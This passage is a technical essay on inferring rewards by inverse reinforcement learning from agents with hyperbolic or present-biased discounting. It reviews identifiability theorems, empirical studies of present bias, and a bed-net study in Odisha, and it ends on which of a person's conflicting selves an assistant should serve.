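These failures do not occur if the observer reuses the agent's own model in the same environment. Every reward function that fits the observed policy then reproduces it by definition. These reward functions also assign the highest Q-value in each state to the same action, so the observer can work out what the agent would do if its choices were not noisy.

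The failure also occurs with exponential discounting. An exponential agent with γ = 1/2 behaves the same way in the gym with rewards of −1, −16 and 30 as with −1, 2 and −6. Under γ = 0.9, exercise is again worth 11 with the first set of rewards and −3.4 with the second. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) had already proved that a reward inferred with the standard exponential models is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policy for another γ, even if the observer knows exactly how the agent behaves.

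The claim in the abstract of the paper on non-exponential discounting that behaviour cannot identify "the correct optimal policy" is easy to misread, because it assumes a discount function other than the agent's. The discussion at the end of the paper refers more precisely to the correct policy "for a different form of discounting".

The inferred reward can also fail when the discount function stays the same but the kind of agent changes, although neither theorem covers this case. After buying a membership, a resolute agent with the same hyperbolic weights as the naive one still values exercising as it did at the start. With rewards of −1, −16 and 30, the rest of the plan is worth 2, so the agent exercises. With rewards of 1, 2 and −6, the rest is worth −1, so the agent goes home. The naive agent's behaviour does not reveal which of these plans is best by its initial preferences.

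A change in the environment can have a similar effect. If two states are equally likely, rewards of 2 and 0 for reaching them fit the same behaviour as rewards of 1 and 1, since both pairs have an expected reward of 1. If the first state becomes 90% likely, the first pair's expected reward rises to 1.8 while the second's stays at 1. Skalse and Abate note that changing only where runs start is harmless for agents that discount exponentially.

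### The exception for resolute agents

As printed, Theorem 9 also covers resolute agents, but the example with states u and v from the previous section contradicts it. In that example, some runs start at v and others reach it from u. A resolute agent's choices at v, between leaving for reward r and continuing for p and then q, therefore reveal both p − r and q. The observer can then calculate p − r + γq for any γ, and so the best choice at v. There is no choice at u. The environment is non-trivial because continuing leads to a state that leaving does not, yet for each γ, all the reward functions that fit the agent's choices give the same optimal policy.

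The proof fails because the gain and the loss do not cancel at every time. If the agent reaches v at time 1, the gain of x for continuing is weighted by 1/2 and the loss of 2x one step later by 1/3. Continuing becomes less attractive by x/6, so the agent's choice frequencies change. Skalse and Abate work through the naive case and say that the other cases follow by analogous reasoning. This is true for sophisticated agents but not for resolute ones.

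Requiring each choice to arise at only one time would not be enough. If all runs start at u, resolute behaviour reveals only p − r + 2q/3, which determines the best choice under γ = 2/3 even though the agent's first weight is 1/2. Theorem 8 avoids the problem because its only choice arises at time 0.

### Assuming the wrong discount function

So far, the observer has known the agent's discount function but applied the inferred reward with a different one. A separate problem arises if the observer assumes the wrong discount function while inferring the reward. This is a realistic worry because published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary considerably.

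Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can have nothing now or 10 one step later, so that waiting is better by 9. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 looks for rewards that give the same difference of 9 under that γ. Rewards of 0 now and about 9.89 later fit and are close to the truth, but 1811 now and 2000 later also fit, since 0.91 × 2000 = 1820. Under the agent's real γ, the 2000 is worth only 1800, so taking the 1811 at once seems better, although that choice would actually give the agent nothing.

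Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, in every non-trivial environment, any error in the discount factor γ can lead to an inferred reward with different optimal policies from the true one. This holds for behavioural models that are unaffected by potential shaping, as the standard exponential models are. They wrote that the policies would "presumably" be similar if the assumed and true values of γ were close, but left the question to later work.

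A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that assuming a γ close to the true one does not restore a guarantee. They measured errors with a STARC distance, which compares reward functions by how they rank policies. To standardise a reward function, they take the version with the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from it by potential shaping or redistribution, and scale it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between two standardised functions. It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Theorem 4 of the 2024 paper states that if the assumed γ is wrong by any amount, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible in any non-trivial environment. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at this distance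 as nearly orthogonal, which is a slight overstatement, since 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

The figure of 0.5 comes from the same ambiguity behind Theorems 8 and 9. Skalse and Abate explain in a longer paper combining these results that two true reward functions can produce identical behaviour under the agent's γ but be a distance of 1 apart when measured with another γ. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so any reward function they infer must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two. If distance is measured with the agent's own γ instead, the reward functions this far apart are those that fit the behaviour under the observer's assumption. Neither argument depends on how close the two values of γ are.

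These are worst-case results. In the example, the observer's advice is wrong only if the later reward exceeds 900. If the observer had assumed γ = 0.901, the reward would have to exceed 9,000. The smaller the error in γ, the larger the rewards needed to cause a wrong choice, and the theorems place no limit on their size. Both papers acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could remove the problem. For example, if only a single transition carries any reward, γ no longer affects which policies are optimal. In the Boltzmann model, a wrong value of β does not cause this problem, because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

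The theorems about a wrong γ cover only exponential discounting. The 2024 paper leaves open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounters, and Skalse and Abate still list the misspecified discount function as further work in their paper on non-exponential agents. A small error in a hyperbolic discount function can also make the inferred reward seriously wrong. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1/9 has a first weight of 0.9, and an observer who assumes k = 0.0989 gives it a first weight of 0.91. The example with 1811 and 2000 then works as before, because only the first weight matters. But this example is one environment with very large inferred rewards. No published theorem shows that a slightly wrong hyperbolic discount function rules out accurate inference in nearly every environment, and none of these results shows how large the error would be for the rewards that people actually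 have.

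## What this means for learning human values from behaviour

The results so far matter for learning human values only if people discount non-exponentially. Economists usually model non-exponential discounting as quasi-hyperbolic, which gives an immediate reward its full weight and multiplies the weight γ^t of every later reward by a present-bias factor. A factor of 1 gives exponential discounting, and a lower factor reduces the weight of all later rewards. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover this form too. Over three steps it can match the hyperbolic form, since a present-bias factor of 3/4 and γ = 2/3 give the gym agent's weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

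### How people discount

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates of the present-bias factor from 28 articles. In each experiment, participants divided a budget between an earlier and a later date at several interest rates. About 77% of the estimates were below 1. The average was 0.98 for money, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and 0.88 for tedious work. With a factor of 0.88 and γ close to 1, 100 minutes of work tomorrow seem about as bad as 88 minutes today.

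Effort is probably the better test of present bias, because people feel the strain of work while they do it but rarely spend money the moment they receive it. But the effort average comes from only nine studies. The less precise estimates also showed more present bias, which suggests that some results showing less of it went unreported. Two corrections for this gave an average of 0.90 to 0.93 for effort, while a third gave 0.99.

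Older experiments with money found a much stronger pattern, in which people are very impatient over short delays and far less so over long ones. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether this reflects what people want or how hard the choices are to evaluate. They gave 500 people ordinary choices between earlier and later payments, along with "atemporal mirrors" of the same choices. A mirror replaces "$50 in 12 months" with "$50 shrunk 12 times", paid immediately. Each shrink is 4%, so the correct value is about $30.60, whatever the person's preferences about time.

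The participants made the same errors in the mirrors, where nobody had to wait for anything, as in the choices with real delays. The implied annual rate of impatience, which would be constant under exponential discounting, fell by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year in the choices with delays and by 4.8 in the mirrors. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the mirrors still gave a present-bias factor of 0.85.

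In a second experiment with 645 people, the decline was only a tenth as strong in decisions that participants were sure of and repeated consistently as in their other decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors account for at least 90% of the decline. The two groups of decisions may differ in other ways, but a third experiment supports a causal link, because choices became more hyperbolic when the researchers presented amounts or dates as arithmetic problems to solve under a time limit. Experiments that measure present bias by moving both payments into the future by the same delay, and checking whether the choice changes, avoid this problem.

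This matters for inverse reinforcement learning because Skalse and Abate treat the discount function as a fixed feature of the agent that the observer knows. If the hyperbolic pattern comes largely from difficult calculations, the apparent discount function will change with how a choice is presented. A function estimated from someone's choices about money may then be wrong for their choices about exercise, and a wrong discount function can seriously distort the inferred reward.

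### Which assumptions reduce the ambiguity

In econometrics, John Rust had shown by 1994 that choices alone do not identify the preferences of an exponential discounter. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extends the result to sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents, which foresee their later choices. Its Theorem 1 states that if the utility of one reference action is set to 0 in every state and period, then for any present-bias factor and any γ, exactly one utility function fits the observed choices. The proof works backwards from the last period, much like the construction of equivalent rewards in Skalse and Abate's Theorem 5.

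In the gym example, going home can serve as the reference action before and after the purchase. The fit state has only one action, so the normalisation sets the reward for enjoying the benefits to 0. For Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent, the remaining rewards are −1 for buying and −1 for exercising. These rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour but omit the benefits of 30 that made exercise worth considering. With β = 1, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 and these rewards would also buy 27% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time, so we cannot even tell from the agent's behaviour whether it is present-biased.

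To learn the discount factors, econometricians add exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some variable changes an action's future consequences but not its present payoff. Abbring and colleagues illustrate them with purchases of margarine. The satisfaction of buying one brand today plausibly depends on its price and the household's habits, but not on the prices of rival brands. Rival prices help predict future prices, though, and these matter to a household that expects to form a habit. If rival prices affect how often the household chooses the brand over a different kind of spread, the household must care about the future.

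A simplified case shows how this identifies the factors. Suppose the observer knows from other choices that a bonus is worth 4 to an agent with β = 1. If promising the bonus one step after an action raises the log odds of that action by 2, the agent gives that step a weight of 2/4 = 1/2. If a bonus worth 6 promised two steps after the action also raises the log odds by 2, the weight there is 2/6 = 1/3. These weights equal the present-bias factor times γ and γ², respectively. Dividing the second by the first gives γ = 2/3, so the present-bias factor is 3/4.

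In the general model, the agent also makes choices in between, and two exclusion restrictions give two polynomial equations in the two discount factors. These equations usually have finitely many solutions. At least three periods are necessary, because with two periods the factors appear only as a product.

Even then, the two factors are hard to estimate separately. In the example, the present-bias factor equals the square of the first weight divided by the second. If the observer measures weights of 0.55 and 0.30 instead of 0.50 and 0.33, the estimated present-bias factor is 1.01, and the agent seems not to be present-biased. Errors of the same size in the other direction give an estimate of 0.55. The product of the two factors varies less, from 0.45 to 0.55. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues also find that they can estimate the product precisely but not the separate factors.

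Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, instead assumes that utility does not change over time. As the final period approaches, a sophisticated agent's choices then change only because less of the future remains, and these changes identify both factors. This takes many observations. With three possible states, the data must cover eight periods, or four if there is also a three-valued variable that the agent's actions do not affect.

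Both approaches assume that the agent gets the same reward in two different situations. Skalse and Abate let each transition have its own reward, so their observer cannot compare two situations known to have the same reward.

### Commitment and new environments

Abbring and colleagues recommend looking directly for preference reversals instead. In an example by the economist Richard Thaler, someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. They also recommend using data on commitment, since an agent that foresees a reversal may want to restrict its own later choices.

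Offering an agent a way to commit could reveal more about its rewards, as the gym example shows. Suppose the sophisticated agent can either go home or sign a contract that obliges it to buy a membership, exercise and enjoy the benefits. With rewards of −1, −16 and 30 for these three steps, the contract is worth 1 at the start, so the agent signs 73% of the time. With rewards of −1, 2 and −6, which produce the same behaviour in the original gym example, the contract is worth −2 and the agent signs 12% of the time. The offer therefore distinguishes the two sets of rewards, provided the contract changes only the agent's freedom to quit.

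The offer works because it places the same agent in a new environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for exponential agents with Boltzmann-like choices. An observer who sees behaviour for the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. In the gym example, behaviour under γ = 0.5 shows that exercising plus half the benefits is worth −1, and behaviour under γ = 0.9 shows that exercising plus nine tenths of the benefits is worth 11. The difference of 12 is 0.4 times the benefits, so the benefits are worth 30.

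Nobody can assign a person a new discount factor, but an observer can look for situations where the same benefits arrive sooner or later. If the benefits came one step later in the gym, a hyperbolic agent would value exercise at −16 + 30/3 = −6 instead of −1, and the observer could again infer the 30 from the difference.

### Bed nets in Odisha

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, applied such methods to households in rural Odisha, India, where malaria is common. A micro-lender offered insecticide-treated bed nets on credit under two contracts. Under the first, a single net cost 173 rupees, about three and a half days' farm wages, and buyers could pay 15 rupees each time to have it re-treated after six and twelve months. The second cost 203 rupees and included both re-treatments. Of the 566 households in the analysis, 141 chose the first contract,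 146 chose the second and the rest bought nothing.

The researchers needed a variable that affected the expected future but not the present payoff, so they used the households' beliefs. Respondents held up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely they thought malaria was without a net, with an untreated net and with a treated one. They also estimated their future income. To help distinguish types of household, the researchers asked each respondent to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. About a quarter reversed at least one preference when both payments were moved three months later.

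The estimated model classifies 36% of households as time-consistent, 48% as naive and 16% as sophisticated. The present-bias factor is 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones, while γ is close to 1. A naive household would treat a cost of 100 rupees in six months like 6 rupees today. These factors are far below the earlier estimates that Mahajan and colleagues list, which range from 0.365 to 0.92. They are also imprecise, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.07, and the naive factor becomes the larger of the two when the model allows time-consistent households a different γ.

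The results depend heavily on which types of household the model assumes. If it treats every household as time-consistent, the same purchases imply that γ is 0.01 per half-year. The preference reversals do little to show which households are time-consistent, because the estimated share of time-consistent households is 35% among those with a reversal and 36% among the others.

For naive agents, the general theory gives only bounds on the two factors. A naive agent's first choice depends on what it wrongly expects to do later, and its later choices reveal only the product of the factors. In the Odisha study, the researchers avoid this problem by assuming that all types share the same γ.

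The second contract was meant to appeal to sophisticated households, which would know that they might otherwise neglect re-treatment. Its buyers re-treated 92% of their nets after six months, compared with 36% under the first contract. Yet in the model's estimates, naive households were more likely to buy it than sophisticated ones, and about two thirds of its buyers were time-consistent. This is possibly because it also let households pay for re-treatment through the loan instead of in cash on the day. Unlike the contract in the gym example, it changed more than the freedom to quit, so buying it was not clear evidence that a household wanted commitment.

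### Biased agents and learning agents

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) addresses this problem with an algorithm that starts with prior probabilities for an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases, and updates them after observing its choices. In one example, a person who sets out for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Under a model that assumes consistent planning, this implies that the person prefers doughnuts, while a model that allows naive hyperbolic discounting can explain the detour as temptation. People who saw the same kinds of choices also explained them by such biases. When two explanations fit the choices equally well, however, the algorithm can favour one only on the basis of the prior probabilities.

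Chan, Critch and Dragan examined a wider range of biases in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021). In their simulations, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. But an observer with the correct model of the bias could learn more about the reward from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. Similarly, the resolute agent in the earlier example with states u and v reveals a reward that an exponential discounter would leave hidden, though only to an observer who knows how the agent discounts.

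Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that such methods assume a person's way of choosing stays fixed, whereas people are often still learning. They consider two kinds of learner. The first kind's average loss, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can find good actions for this learner by copying its most recent choice, but no method can guarantee learning how large the rewards are. The second kind makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach the true values. The observer can recover the sizes of this learner's rewards from its choice frequencies, provided the total of the rewards is known.

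The paper leaves out discounting by setting γ to 1, so it does not cover people who are both learning and present-biased. Their behaviour would be hard to interpret. For example, someone who buys a gym membership and stops going may have given in to present bias, or may have discovered that they dislike the gym.

### Which self should an assistant serve?

Even an assistant that knows the gym agent's rewards and discount function exactly needs a standard for deciding what is good for the agent. It could serve the planning self, which weighs everything from the start, the acting self, which decides at the moment of exercise, or an exponential ideal, which removes the present-bias factor and keeps γ = 2/3. With the original rewards, buying the membership and exercising is the best plan for the planning self and under the ideal, but the acting self wants to go home. If the membership cost 2.5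 instead of 1, the full plan would be worth −0.5 to the planning self and about 0.17 under the ideal, so these two standards would disagree as well.

The argument for favouring the planning self is that it chooses without an immediate temptation and is often the one who asks for help. People who sign up for commitments side with it against their later selves. But planning to exercise is easy, because the planning self gives the effort only half its weight and leaves a later self to make it.

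The acting self bears the burden and has the most recent information, so overriding it is paternalistic. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), propose a welfare standard that does not automatically dismiss either self. Roughly, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. This protects people from an outsider's theory of what they really want, but it cannot rank going to the gym against skipping it, because the agent favours exercise at one time and rejects it at another.

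Economists often use the exponential ideal. O'Donoghue and Rabin, for example, judge welfare from a long-run perspective in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, all earlier selves agree on how to trade off two future dates, and only the self at the first of those dates disagrees. Removing the present-bias factor keeps the trade-off that the earlier selves agree on. Under true hyperbolic discounting, the earlier selves also disagree with one another, so the agent's own preferences do not single out any γ and someone else has to choose it.

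The choice of standard can have serious consequences. In Odisha, the median extra cost of malaria due to present bias was about four times the price of a net. But the model estimates that many households discount the costs of malaria to a level that is low compared with that price. An assistant that judges by exponential discounting would urge these households to buy a net, while one that judges by their preferences at the time of choice might not.

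When a choice reflects a miscalculation, an assistant may be able to help by showing what the options are worth, without favouring one of the person's conflicting preferences over another. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Such help would not resolve a conflict that remains after the person understands the options.

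Choice data alone cannot show which standard is right. Theorem 1 of Abbring and colleagues holds for every present-bias factor, including 1, so an observer can always explain a sophisticated agent's choices without a conflict between selves. In the gym example, the exponential discounter with rewards of −1, −1 and 0 makes the same choices as the sophisticated agent, and it is best off at home by all three standards. An offer of commitment could show that the conflict is real, but not which self the assistant should favour. The same agent makes both the plan to exercise and the decision to quit, and a model that predicts both perfectly makes the same predictions whichever self the assistant's designers favour.
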